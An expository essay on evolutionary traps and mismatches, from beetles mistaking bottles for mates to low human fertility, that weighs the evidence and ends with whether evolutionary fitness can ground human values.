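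The biologists tested this by placing four bottles side by side on open ground. According to their results, quoted in KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour, and all six males that mounted bottles stayed until the biologists removed them. Rentz (2011), in *Beetles on bottle*, adds that bottles of other colours, sizes and shapes attracted no beetles, and that ants killed many of the males that stayed.

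In an interview for Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* (2011), Gwynne explained that male beetles evolved to prefer the largest brown female they could find, because larger females have more eggs. This preference needed no upper limit as long as no female was as big as a bottle.

This test was very small. It didn't offer the males a bottle and a female together, so it shows that the bottles attracted them but not that they preferred bottles to females. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize WINNER* notes that nobody had studied whether the bottles harmed the beetle population. KUNC reports that brewers removed the bumps to protect the beetles, but Gwynne told Live Science that he and Rentz couldn't verify a similar claim. Rentz thinks habitat destruction is a much greater threat to the beetles.

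The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen had already studied exaggerated stimuli under more controlled conditions. He found that oystercatchers, which usually lay about three eggs, preferred a clutch of five and would try to sit on a giant model egg instead of their own. Herring gull chicks get food by pecking at a red spot on a parent's bill. In 1950 Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported that chicks pecked about a quarter more often at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli. These experiments are better evidence of preference than the beetle study, but they don't show how often wild animals meet anything similar.

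Mayflies find water by looking for horizontally polarised light, whose waves vibrate mainly from side to side. Robertson and Hutto describe field experiments from 1998 in which György Kriska and colleagues showed that some asphalt reflects this light so uniformly that it attracts mayflies more strongly than a pond does. The mayflies lay their eggs on the road, and all the eggs die.

### How common are evolutionary traps?

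*Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) introduced the term "evolutionary trap" for cases in which a sudden change caused by people makes a once reliable cue misleading. An ecological trap is the special case in which animals choose a bad place to live.

Robertson and Hutto distinguish three ways an ecological trap can arise. A place may become more attractive but no better, as when people plant shrubs that a bird uses as a sign of good habitat. It may become worse but look the same, as when foresters spray a wood and kill the insects but leave the leaves green. Or it may become both more attractive and worse, for instance if the spray also made the leaves glisten.

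To demonstrate a trap, a researcher has to show that animals like the worse habitat at least as much as the better one, and that they survive or breed less well there. Robertson and Hutto checked 45 papers that claimed to have found a trap or that other biologists had cited as examples. Only eight contained a reasonable measure of preference, and only five met the full standard. Many of the others relied on counts of nests or animals to measure preference, but animals can crowd into a habitat because stronger rivals have taken the better places.

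Three of the five studies had stronger evidence because they compared several sites of each kind. One was the mayfly study, and another found that dragonflies prefer pools of oil to water and die in the oil. The third was about indigo buntings, small songbirds that nest near the edges of forests. Researchers cut clearings of different shapes and found that older males preferred the ones with more edge. Birds in these clearings raised fewer young, probably because edges also attract predators.

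A later review, *Ecological traps* (2016), found that most research still focused on a few neighbouring patches of habitat and on the animals' behaviour, although conservationists mainly need to know whether traps cause populations to decline. *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation* (2016) described traps as increasingly common. This is plausible because people are changing more of the world, but nobody has tested a random sample of species and cues, and biologists tend to look for traps where they already suspect them.

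Pest controllers also set traps of this kind on purpose. Faunalytics' *Managing Wildlife Through 'Evolutionary Traps'* summarises a review of 594 papers, of which 44 clearly described such traps in use and 27 had enough data for analysis. Most of the 27 reported large reductions in the target population. These results show that misleading cues can do serious harm, but we can't infer how often accidental ones are as harmful, because pest controllers chose cues they expected to work.

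### How fast can a population escape?

In the woodland example, suppose that daughters choose woods as their mothers did, and that a pair has to raise two young to replace itself. When green is right only 20% of the time, birds that prefer green decline by 30% in each generation, while birds that choose at random hold steady. If the random choosers start as 1% of the population, they take about 13 generations to become half of it. By then the population has shrunk to about 2% of its original size, for example from 500 birds to about ten.

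The population does much better if the unusual 1% prefer bare woods. It falls to a low of about 14% of its original size after eight generations, when those preferring bare woods are in the majority, and recovers fully after another ten. A population's survival can therefore depend on which variants it contains. Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that a trap can cause extinction if numbers fall below a critical level before the population adapts.

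More detailed models give some idea of which ecological traps are most dangerous. *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (2012) finds that extinction is more likely when existing habitat deteriorates than when people add a new, misleading one, though rapid evolution could save many populations. In the model from *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* (Hale, Treml and Swearer, 2015), traps do the most harm when they make up a large share of the habitat, are very attractive and greatly reduce fitness.

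A population can also escape without changing its preferences if it becomes able to cope with what it prefers. *Evolution of parasitoid host preference and performance* (Kruitwagen, Beukeboom and colleagues, 2022) models insects whose larvae develop inside other insects. When a new host species arrives that can kill the larvae, the insects may evolve either to avoid it or to overcome its defences.

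Red-bellied black snakes in Australia seem to have evolved both an aversion to cane toads and resistance to their poison. People brought the toads to Australia in 1935, and many snakes died from eating them. In 2006 Ben Phillips and Richard Shine reported that snakes from areas with toads were less willing to eat them and more resistant to their poison than snakes from areas without toads. These differences had appeared in fewer than 23 generations. Phillips and Shine could not teach snakes in the laboratory to avoid toads, which suggests that the wild snakes had evolved the aversion rather than learned it. Field measurements like this are rare, so we can't say how quickly animals typically adapt to such a change.

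Learning can be much faster than evolution, but an animal can learn from a mistake only if it survives and notices the result. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) explains why animals often fail to learn this way. A frog that lays eggs in a pond may leave before the pond dries up, so it never finds out that its tadpoles died. Gannets that follow fishing boats get an easy meal of discarded fish each time, although this food is unsuitable for their chicks. Learning strengthens the gannets' mistake because the reward is immediate and they don't connect the harm with the food.

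Learned caution can be just as hard to correct. *Predator or provider?* models how animals respond to people and finds that animals that learn quickly from a bad encounter may come to avoid everyone. They then never meet the harmless people who could change their behaviour. Animals can also mislead each other. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* describes young reef fish that settle on dead coral, which they would otherwise rarely choose, because adults already live there.

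### Is the taste for sugar and fat a mismatch?

The best-known human example is our taste for sugar and fat. According to the essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, calories were scarce 50,000 years ago, so people who liked sugar and fat left more descendants. A scoop of ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors ate, and people with the same tastes eat too much of it. *Evolution of the polycrisis* also describes eating too much sugar as a human evolutionary trap, and notes that researchers who study people usually say "mismatch" instead.

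The evidence is better for some parts of this account than for others. The inborn liking for sweetness is probably an adaptation, since cats, which eat almost only meat, have lost the working version of a gene needed to taste sugar. But sugar was not scarce for all foragers. The Hadza of Tanzania get a good deal of their energy from honey in some seasons, and call it their favourite food.

Modern food can make people overeat. In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues kept 20 adults in a research clinic for four weeks and let them eat as much as they liked. Each volunteer spent two weeks on highly processed food and two weeks on simpler food. On the processed diet they ate about 500 calories a day more and gained 0.9 kilograms, and on the simpler diet they lost about the same amount. The experiment was short, but it shows cause and effect more clearly than surveys can.

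However, Hall's team offered meals with equal amounts of sugar, fat and calories on both diets. Something else about the processed food must have led people to eat more, perhaps that they could eat it faster. An evolved appetite may still be responsible, but a simple craving for sugar and fat doesn't explain this result.

The weakest claim is that the taste now lowers fitness. The essay suggests that people who eat chocolate get fat, have fewer dates and reproduce less, but it offers no data. Severe obesity does make it harder to conceive, but heart disease and diabetes do much of their harm after people have had their children, when selection is weak. In 2010 Sean Byars and colleagues used the health records of women in Framingham, Massachusetts, to predict that selection would make the women's descendants slightly stouter. Most of these women had their children before obesity became common,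 so the result may not hold today.

The sugar example is good evidence that an evolved taste can damage people's health in a new environment. We don't yet know whether the taste for sugar also lowers fitness, which it must do to count as a mismatch in the strict sense.

### Which drives still work?

Evolved drives can still work in a new environment, but failures are more memorable, so a list of traps can give the impression that drives usually fail. Symons points out that an environment counts as new if even one feature that matters to a species has moved outside its old range. Most other features may be unchanged. Gravity, temperature and conditions in the womb are mostly what they were for our ancestors. People everywhere develop much the same bodies, and pain still protects them from fire.

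Old cues can also help animals respond to new things. As Symons notes, people step out of the way of trucks even though nobody has evolved a truck detector. They can see large objects approaching and don't want one to hit them. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* describes Australian bush rats that react more strongly to unfamiliar predators if these are closely related to predators they already know. Prey whose ancestors lived among many kinds of predator are also more likely to flee from a new one without learning to do so.

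Some drives adjust to conditions the animal can detect. In *From fitness to utility*, Sterelny gives the example of male cuttlefish, which guard resources if they are large and imitate females if they are small. All the males follow the same rule, which produces the behaviour that suits their size. But he suspects that salmon would keep dying after they breed even if their rivers became safe, because their behaviour doesn't depend on the river's safety.

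Great tits in England provided a natural test of a drive that depends on conditions. A fat bird is less likely to starve but easier for a hawk to catch. Pesticides wiped out the sparrowhawks in many areas around 1960, and the hawks returned after farmers stopped using the worst of these chemicals. In 1995 Andrew Gosler and colleagues reported that great tits were heavier while the hawks were absent and lighter again after the hawks returned. Although the pesticides were new, the birds were still responding to an old trade-off between starving and being caught.

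Drives that guide learning can still work after even stranger changes. In the twentieth century, British tits learned to peck through milk bottle caps and drink the cream. Their ancestors had never seen a bottle, but hunger made the birds explore, and the cream rewarded them at once. Some wild primates have learned to deactivate snares. A child doesn't need an inherited fear of electric sockets if it can feel pain and understand a parent's warning.

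Whether a drive still works in a new environment depends mainly on whether its cue still predicts success often enough, given the stakes. If it doesn't, the animal may still learn to do better, provided it survives the error and can perceive and recognise the consequences. The tits tasted the cream straight away, whereas a mayfly never sees what happens to its eggs on the road. The overall amount of change in the environment matters less. A city differs from a savannah in thousands of ways that have no effect on thirst, while the beetles would probably have ignored a slightly different bottle.

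### Do people execute adaptations or pursue fitness?

In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers disagreed about how to apply evolution to people living in conditions unlike those in which humans evolved. Behavioural ecologists such as Paul Turke measured whether people's current behaviour increased their reproductive success. Evolutionary psychologists, including Symons, Tooby and Cosmides, wanted to identify the mental mechanisms that past selection had produced.

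A chess program illustrates the term "adaptation-executers". If the program scores a queen as worth nine pawns, it will guard its queen and look as if it wants to win. In a version of chess where the first player to lose every piece wins, it would still guard its queen. It follows rules that used to lead to winning, just as a beetle that tries to mate with a bottle follows rules that used to lead to offspring.

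The behavioural ecologist Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that a single rule, such as maximising the number of offspring reared to maturity, could produce very different behaviour in different circumstances. Citing Tooby and Cosmides's argument against an all-purpose fitness maximiser, Symons replied that relying on such a rule would be like writing a chess program whose only instruction was to win.

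Behavioural ecologists found many cases in which people who behaved in a certain way had more children. On Ifaluk, a small Pacific atoll, Turke found that parents who had daughters first ended up with more surviving children than parents who had sons first, apparently because girls helped look after their younger siblings. Napoleon Chagnon reported in 1988 that Yanomamö men in the Amazon who had killed someone had about three times as many children as men who had not. The killers were older on average, but they also had more children than other men of the same age.

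Turke took Chagnon's result as evidence that striving for a fierce reputation is an adaptation that appears in suitable conditions. Symons disagreed because the correlation fits almost any account of the men's psychology. Chagnon assumed that people copy successful strategies and seek whatever their culture admires. Symons argued that if killers had had fewer children, Chagnon would hardly have concluded that these assumptions were false. Such correlations can also leave out men who have died, which matters here because violent men may die young.

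Symons preferred evidence from cases where behaviour seems to reduce fitness. About half of the men and a third of the women among the Efe, foragers in the Ituri Forest of central Africa, smoked tobacco or cannabis. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked back, all for a 12-hour supply. Smoking damaged their health, and men who smoked were poorer, while richer men were more likely to marry. Symons thought that a behavioural ecologist would have to look for a hidden benefit, whereas an evolutionary psychologist could use the drugs to learn which brain mechanisms they act on. Smoking seems to have lowered men's fitness, though the figures don't include a direct comparison of how many children smokers and non-smokers had.

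Austin Hughes called it "very weak methodologically" to explain present behaviour by past advantages. He had a point, since nobody can count the children of people who liked honey 50,000 years ago. Tooby and Cosmides replied that the present consequences of a trait cannot have caused it. In their view, behaviour is still adaptive only to the extent that present conditions happen to resemble past ones, so a match between behaviour and fitness itself needs to be explained.

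This reply seems right about causes, but it doesn't make claims about the past any easier to test. Measuring reproduction can't identify old drives, though it is still useful for finding out where they continue to lead to more descendants. The Efe smokers show that people don't always act as fitness maximisers, but we can't tell from them how often people's behaviour happens to come close.

Sterelny sees a place for both approaches. He argues that models of people as fitness maximisers have worked well in small traditional societies, where they help to explain choices such as how far apart women space their births. The models can fit even quite new customs. Meriam men in the Torres Strait hunt turtles for status with shop-bought equipment, and this may well raise their fitness. This kind of hunting is too recent for natural selection to have adapted them to it, so the fit depends on their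 flexibility and on what they learn from others.

In small societies, Sterelny argues, children get most of their values from their parents and their parents' close associates, so values that seriously reduce reproduction tend to die out. Competition between groups may also have removed harmful customs, though he accepts that its importance is controversial. In large societies, children learn from many more people, and both effects weaken. People are still good at getting what they want, but what they want is less reliably good for their fitness.

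The argument explains why fitness models are common in research on foragers and rare in research on city dwellers, but it relies more on reasoning about how values spread than on measurements of how closely children's values matched their parents'. Sterelny's most useful point is that preferences that lower fitness may not produce the feedback that false beliefs do. Someone who misjudges the depth of a river gets wet and can correct the mistake, but someone who cares more about scholarship than about having children may get exactly what they want, with no sign that their fitness is low.

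## Does low human fertility show that evolved drives have failed?

People who think evolved drives have failed usually point to falling birth rates. People in rich countries have more food and better medicine than their ancestors did, yet they have fewer children. The usual measure is the total fertility rate, which Our World in Data explains as the number of children a woman would have if, at each age, she had them at the current rate for women of that age. The United Nations' latest official figures, in *World Population Prospects 2024*, put the world rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990.

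Where few people die young, a population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. Intelpoint's *While Africa's total fertility rate remains the highest in 2025* gives most of the regional rates below, and the approximate ones are rounded United Nations estimates.

| Region | Children per woman, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Africa | 3.95 |
| Oceania | 2.13 |
| Asia | 1.87 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1.78 |
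| Northern America | about 1.6 |
| Europe | about 1.4 |

In 1955 the rates for Asia and Latin America were both above 5.8.

These rates exaggerate the decline a little, because they drop when people postpone having children. According to Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025), the average age of mothers has risen by about three years since 1995 in richer regions and in countries such as China and India. When that age rises by a tenth of a year each year, the annual rate falls by about 10%, even if women end up with just as many children. But correcting for this would raise Europe's rate only to about 1.6.

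### Why do people have fewer children?

One explanation for low fertility is that selection gave people a desire for sex, and contraception lets them satisfy it without having children. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, notes that many evolutionary psychologists hold this view but have done almost no theoretical work on it. Contraception makes small families easier to have, but it doesn't explain why people want them. Birth rates began to fall in France around the start of the nineteenth century and in most of Europe between 1880 and 1920, long before the pill, and many couples relied on withdrawal, which needs no technology. In sub-Saharan Africa, women who use contraception often have more children than women who don't.

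A second explanation is that parents have fewer children so that they can do more for each one. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) argues that foragers evolved to make this trade-off well. Hunting and gathering take many years to learn, so parents benefited from noticing how much a child gained from extra help. Wage economies reward schooling in the same way, and parents respond by spending more on fewer children.

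Suppose parents have 12 units of resources to divide equally among their children. In a dangerous environment, six children get 2 units each and raise an average of 0.6 children each, which makes 3.6 grandchildren. Three children get 4 units each and raise two each, which makes six grandchildren. Two children get 6 units each and raise 2.2 each, which makes 4.4 grandchildren, so three is the best number of children to have. In a safe and rich country, nearly every child survives and might raise two children however little the parents spend. Six children then lead to 12 grandchildren, and two children lead to only four. But extra spending still improves a child's education and income, so parents who respond to those benefits will keep their families small.

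Kaplan and colleagues add that physiology partly affected how many children foragers had. A well-fed woman conceives again sooner, so more food led to more births, but money in a bank doesn't have this effect. People also delay having children while they study, train and look for a suitable partner, and fertility declines with age, so many have fewer children than they wanted. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* mentions other changes that make large families harder to raise. Children no longer help to produce food, and fewer relatives are around to look after them.

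Status can also compete with childbearing. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd pointed out that influential positions are scarce and take people years to win, often years when they could be raising children. As Colleran notes, most people can become parents, but only one person can run a company. People who reach such positions are highly visible, and others may copy their way of life, including having small families.

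Lesley Newson and colleagues suggested that people encourage their relatives to have children slightly more than they encourage anyone else. When people move away for school or work, they hear less of this encouragement. Other models show how small-family norms could spread from educated groups to less educated neighbours, which might explain why groups whose birth rates began to fall later had less education when the decline started.

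Colleran points out that most of these models assume that high-status people already have fewer children, so they explain how small families spread but not how they began. It is also hard to tell whether people are copying their successful neighbours or responding to the same costs. Still, some evidence favours a large role for customs. *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition* (2025) confirms that countries with more schooling, higher incomes or lower death rates tend to have lower fertility. But within countries over the past 60 years, improvements in these conditions were only weakly related to how far fertility fell. Rising costs may therefore have started many of the declines, and imitation and local customs may then have affected how fast and how far they went.

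### Do small families pay off later?

A small family could still be good for fitness if its children did so well that they left more descendants. In 1995 Hillard Kaplan and colleagues tested this with 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, by comparing how many children and grandchildren the men had. If small families increased fitness, men with a moderate number of children should have had the most grandchildren. Instead, the number of grandchildren rose almost in a straight line with the number of children. Children with fewer siblings got more education and earned more, but this didn't lead to enough extra grandchildren to make up for the smaller family.

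The Albuquerque study covered only men and followed their families for only two generations. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) used much better data. It began with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to trace their descendants to the end of 2009. These people had 1.7 children on average, while their parents had 3.2.

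Because some descendants were still young in 2009, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each was likely to have and multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the original person. For example, a newborn great-grandchild expected to have 1.9 children contributed 1.9 × 1/8, or about 0.24. They summed these values over all descendants to estimate the original person's fitness.

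Small families helped children get ahead. People from families of one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher, and incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher, than people from families of seven or more. The benefit was largest in families that already had high status. It lasted into later generations but shrank. Family size accounted for 2.0% of the differences in education among the original group, 1.1% among their children and 0.3% among their grandchildren.

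The more children people had, the higher their estimated fitness, with a correlation of 0.84 and no sign of levelling off even in the largest families. People who grew up in families of seven or more also had slightly higher estimated fitness than people from small families. The number of children that would have maximised fitness was therefore far above the average of 1.7.

The method would miss any benefit of small families that appeared only after 2009, because it assumes that all living descendants will have children at the average Swedish rates for their age and sex. Sweden also had no famine or war on its soil during the years studied, and some biologists have proposed that high-status families do best in rare disasters. Colleran reports that modellers have found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which this would favour small families. The study also compares people who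 chose their family sizes, and those who had many children may have been healthier to begin with. But after four generations, anyone who thinks small families maximise fitness needs to show when the benefit would appear.

Having a small family may sometimes have been an evolutionary advantage in the past. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* used church registers to follow three generations in Finland in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Among landless families, each additional birth added less to the mother's fitness, because children in large families were less likely to grow up and have children of their own. Landowning families showed no such overall loss. Having fewer children than possible seems to have made more evolutionary sense for poor people living in dangerous conditions than it does for people who are prosperous and safe.

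### Did foragers limit their families too?

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala argues that a desire for sex was never enough for reproduction, because a baby dies without years of care. Contraception therefore didn't break a simple link between the two. People also evolved to want children and to protect them, and they have always weighed these desires against others. Foragers, for example, could limit their families by killing or neglecting infants. On this view, people today still pursue what selection made them want, but their circumstances have changed the balance among those desires.

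Sotala's figures come from the book *The Anthropology of Childhood*. The Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children because parents on the move could not carry and guard them all. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family. Two anthropologists recorded 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of which ended in infanticide. These groups are not typical of all foragers, but Colleran also concludes that every population has probably tried to control reproduction in some way.

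The claim that foragers had small families is weaker. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado found that Ache women living in the forest bore about eight children each, so more than six would survive even if a fifth died. In 1993 Gillian Bentley and colleagues compared 57 traditional societies and found an average of 5.6 births per woman among foragers and 6.6 among intensive farmers. Roughly 57% of forager children survive to 15, so about 3.2 of those 5.6 would. Foragers had fewer children than many farmers, but they raised about twice as many as Europeans do now. This also counts against Robin Hanson's suggestion, which Sotala cites, that wealth is returning people to a forager's way of life, at least as far as birth rates are concerned.

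Foragers' restraint may also have affected fitness differently. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* reports that !Kung mothers in the Kalahari carry their children for longer where there are more predators, which delays the next pregnancy. In 1986 Nicholas Blurton Jones estimated that gaps of about four years between births left !Kung women with the most surviving children, because shorter gaps forced them to carry too much. But two years later, Renee Pennington and Henry Harpending found that !Kung women with more births had more surviving children. If Blurton Jones was right, waiting raised a mother's fitness, which does not seem to have happened in Uppsala.

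Sotala's point about desires is better supported. He cites a 2022 survey in which 22% of Michigan adults neither had nor wanted children. The survey covered only one state, but it suggests that most people still want children. In reply to a critic, he accepts that familiar drives can have new consequences, and that birth rates below replacement might count as a large change. He thinks it matters more that most people still want children and try to have them. That is a reasonable view of human motives, but it doesn't conflict with the finding that people have far fewer children than would maximise their fitness.

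### Will selection raise fertility again?

If people who want large families have more children, and those children want large families too, low fertility might be temporary. *Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models how this could happen through culture alone. Children acquire preferences from their parents, but they can adopt only the ways of life they see around them. At first everyone has a large family, although 80% would prefer a way of life that leads to a small one. When someone introduces such a way of life, it spreads quickly and fertility falls. People who don't prefer it keep having large families, and their share of the population grows.

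Suppose the 20% who prefer large families have four children per couple and everyone else has 1.5. If people marry others with the same preference and children always share it, the share who prefer large families rises to 40% after one generation and 64% after two. Average fertility rises from 2.0 children per couple to 2.5 and then 3.1.

This recovery depends on children staying like their parents. If couples in large families had four children each, but 60% of those children adopted their neighbours' habits, each generation of the group would be only 0.8 times the size of the one before. New ways of life could also appeal to people who resisted the old ones. Kolk and colleagues conclude that low fertility may last if new ways of life keep appearing quickly.

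Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, base their forecast on genes instead. They use the breeder's equation with a heritability of 0.3 and assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for random counts. The average child then comes from a family with one more child than the average woman has. Where women have 1.5 children on average, the average child comes from a family of 2.5 children, because large families contribute many children to the average and childless women contribute none. Multiplying this gap of one child by the heritability gives a rise of 0.3 children per woman each generation. At 30 years per generation, fertility would take 60 years to rise from 1.5 to 2.1.

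Collins and Page apply this rule to countries where the long decline in fertility has ended, and keep the United Nations' method for the rest.

| Forecast for 2095–2100 | Without heritability | With heritability |
|---|---|---|
| World fertility | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| European fertility | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North American fertility | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population in 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

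The result depends heavily on the heritability of fertility, which is hard to estimate. Collins and Page chose 0.3 as the middle of a range from 0.2 to 0.4, drawn mostly from studies of twins and families. In 2015 Felix Tropf and colleagues estimated that common genetic variants explained only about 10% of the differences in how many children people had. At 10%, fertility would take 180 years to rise from 1.5 to 2.1, but their method misses rare variants, so the true heritability is probably higher.

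Heritability can also change. In Denmark it was close to zero before the decline in fertility and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during it. In France, *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that the link between women's family size and their parents' halved between the generation of the late 1920s and that of the 1960s. Most studies elsewhere found no such weakening. Because these studies measure learned as well as genetic resemblance, they bear more directly on Kolk's model than on Collins and Page's.

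The main objection is that culture changes faster than genes. Even with a heritability of 0.3, selection would add only about 0.01 children per woman each year, while the world rate fell by about 0.03 a year between 1990 and 2024. European fertility was about 1.6 in the early 2010s. Selection at that rate alone would have raised it to about 1.7 by 2025, but it fell to about 1.4. A decade is too short to refute a forecast for 2100, but the decline shows that other influences can easily outweigh selection for a while. *How Long Will Population Fall?* also points out that Collins and Page assume the underlying decline will soon stop near the replacement level, while other researchers think it could go much further.

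Collins and Page accept that new ways of life could delay the recovery. But they argue that people who still have large families have already resisted contraception, careers and other attractions of modern life, so anything that lowered their fertility would have to be of a different kind. This makes an eventual recovery plausible, since birth rates can't fall indefinitely and selection continues as long as differences in fertility are heritable, but none of these models can predict when it will happen.

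### What has failed?

Most people in rich countries do not maximise their fitness. The Uppsala and Albuquerque studies are good evidence for this because they tested for a delayed benefit of small families and found none. But people never evolved a drive to maximise fitness, so their failure to do so doesn't show that a drive has failed.

People's evolved drives now lead to different results. Sexual desire produces fewer births than it used to, but someone without any would probably have even fewer children, so it still seems to raise fitness. A desire for children may matter more than before, because people can now choose whether to have them. The effects of seeking status are mixed. In Uppsala, men from higher-status families had more children than other men, mainly because fewer of them were childless, but this advantage disappeared in the next generation. The urge to invest heavily in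 a few children is the best candidate for a mismatch in the strict sense, because it still helps children succeed but now seems to leave parents with fewer descendants.

Whether humans have failed as a species is a separate question, and the answer depends on how success is measured. Humans have done extremely well by numbers, with more than eight billion people alive. Geruso and Spears (2023) report that demographers expect the world's population to start shrinking within the lifetimes of children born today. If it peaked at ten billion and women then had an average of 1.5 children, it would fall to about 350 million in ten generations. They warn that a very small population could be more vulnerable to extinction, so long-lasting low fertility might matter a great deal if success means survival. But population size is a poor guide to whether our drives work. It grew from about one billion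 to eight billion in little more than 200 years, mainly because fewer children died, while our inherited drives can hardly have changed.

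## Does fitness tell us what is worth valuing?

Most people in rich countries leave fewer descendants than they could, and few seem to regret it. Whether they should regret it depends on whether fitness is a standard our values ought to meet, and we can't learn that from birth records.

### Is the more evolved also the better?

Herbert Spencer thought evolution could guide ethics. In *The Evolution of Conduct*, a chapter of *The Data of Ethics* (1879), he argued that as people live closer together, their conduct becomes less warlike and more cooperative, and that it "gains ethical sanction" in proportion to this change. The Spectator summarised his theory in 1880 as holding that good conduct is relatively more evolved conduct, and that evolution reaches its limit when each individual's life is greatest in both length and breadth.

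Spencer used "more evolved" to describe conduct that makes life longer and broader, not conduct that increases fitness. A male redback spider that lets a female eat him has high fitness, but his life is neither long nor broad. Anyone who wants to base ethics on evolution has to decide which of its results to admire.

The biologist T. H. Huxley, a defender of Darwin, attacked this kind of reasoning in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but pointed out that immoral ones had too, so thieves and murderers "follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". Knowing how both kinds of feeling arose gives us no new reason to prefer one of them. He also thought the word "fittest" misleads people because it suggests "best". If the climate cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae.

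These two arguments are hard to answer, but Huxley went further and claimed that ethical progress depends on combating the process that produced us. He thought that success in the struggle for existence takes ruthless self-assertion, while virtue takes self-restraint. His conclusion doesn't follow, because a feeling's evolutionary success gives us no more reason to resist it than to trust it. Selection also favoured parental love and help between siblings, and Huxley himself noted that wolves could not hunt in packs if they attacked one another.

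The philosopher G. E. Moore gave the objection its best-known form in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Spencer had shown at most that some conduct was more evolved. To conclude that it was better, he needed another premise, and Moore could find no argument for one. Moore used "naturalistic fallacy" to mean treating "good" as if it simply meant some natural property, such as being pleasant or more evolved. He tested such definitions by asking whether a question stays open. Someone who knows that an act will lead to more descendants can still sensibly ask whether it is good, which would be a silly question if "good" meant "leading to more descendants".

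The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* reports that some philosophers still build theories on Moore's open-question test, while others dismiss it as a crude fallacy. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. Goodness might likewise turn out to be a natural property, even if "good" and the term for that property differ in meaning. But chemists needed evidence that water was H₂O, and anyone who claims that goodness is fitness would likewise need an argument. Moore's complaint that Spencer left out a step therefore stands even if the test fails.

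Spencer did offer a link in his next chapter, where he judged life by whether it brought more pleasant feeling than unpleasant. Conduct that produced more life would then be better, as long as life was pleasant on the whole. Moore replied that if pleasure is what counts, more life isn't always better, even when life is pleasant. For example, a life of 80 years with 1 unit of pleasure a year contains 80 units, while a life of 40 years with 3 units a year contains 120. Someone who cares only about pleasure should therefore prefer the shorter life.

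Moore allowed that evolution might have been progress on the whole, and that more evolved conduct might usually be better. But we could know this only after working out what is better, so we couldn't derive our values from the history of life. He also allowed that evolutionary theory can help us see what is achievable and how to achieve it, though this use is modest.

### A modern version

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Values*, which Francis Heylighen, Cliff Joslyn and Valentin Turchin wrote in 1993 and revised in 2001, tries to avoid the fallacy. They accept that nobody can derive basic values from nature, but hold that values must be consistent with natural selection. Selection prefers some states to others, they argue, so it has an implicit value. This value is survival or, once we include reproduction, fitness, meaning the probability that our genes or memes (pieces of culture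 that people copy) will still be around in future generations. Because those who stop innovating eventually lose to those who don't, they add growth, and conclude that the ultimate good is for evolution itself to continue. (Heylighen's later account starts from self-maintenance instead.)

If people's values lead them to die out, those values may disappear too, so anyone who wants a way of life to last should take this into account. Moore allowed this kind of advice about means, but it doesn't show that lasting values are better than short-lived ones. A celibate religious order that attracts no recruits will vanish, yet its members may have been right about how to live.

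Heylighen and colleagues' case for survival as the primary value requires selection to have a preference, but it has none. A gene can spread through a whole species while driving it towards extinction, and nothing in the process prevents this. Even if selection did prefer survival, we could still ask why we should agree with it, which is an old objection to Spencer that applies equally here.

Heylighen and colleagues use the test case of a world where opioid drugs make everyone perfectly happy but which cannot last. Evolutionary values give us reason to reject it, but a simple concern for happiness might too, since a short period of bliss could contain less happiness than thousands of years of ordinary life. A better test is a drugged world that lasts indefinitely, where people stay healthy, raise enough children to replace themselves and otherwise lie in bed. This world does well on survival,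 so anyone who still finds it appalling must be relying on some other value. The demand for growth might rule it out, but Heylighen and colleagues defend growth as a means of survival, and this world survives without it.

Greed and aggression are also a problem for the theory. Heylighen and colleagues grant that selection has favoured such feelings because it has worked on genes, not on humanity as a whole, and they want a shared code of ethics to correct them. This aim is sensible, but selection doesn't favour traits for their benefit to humanity, so the decision to put humanity first has to come from somewhere else.

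### Are your interests those of your genes?

Fitness might still matter to each of us if whatever spread our genes was also good for us. The psychologist Keith Stanovich argued in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004) that it often isn't. He drew on Richard Dawkins's picture of organisms as vehicles that genes build to carry them into the next generation. In simple organisms, genes largely fix the responses in advance. A honeybee that dies stinging a mammal helps her genes spread, and she probably has few aims of her own that could conflict with that.

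Stanovich compared more complicated animals to a Mars rover. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so engineers can't steer the rover around every rock. They have to give it general goals and let it work out the details.

An organism with general goals can pursue them in ways that don't help its genes. A couple who use contraception may get what they want without passing on their genes. Stanovich held that people act rationally when they serve their own goals, and that some evolutionary psychologists had confused this with acting in ways that spread their genes.

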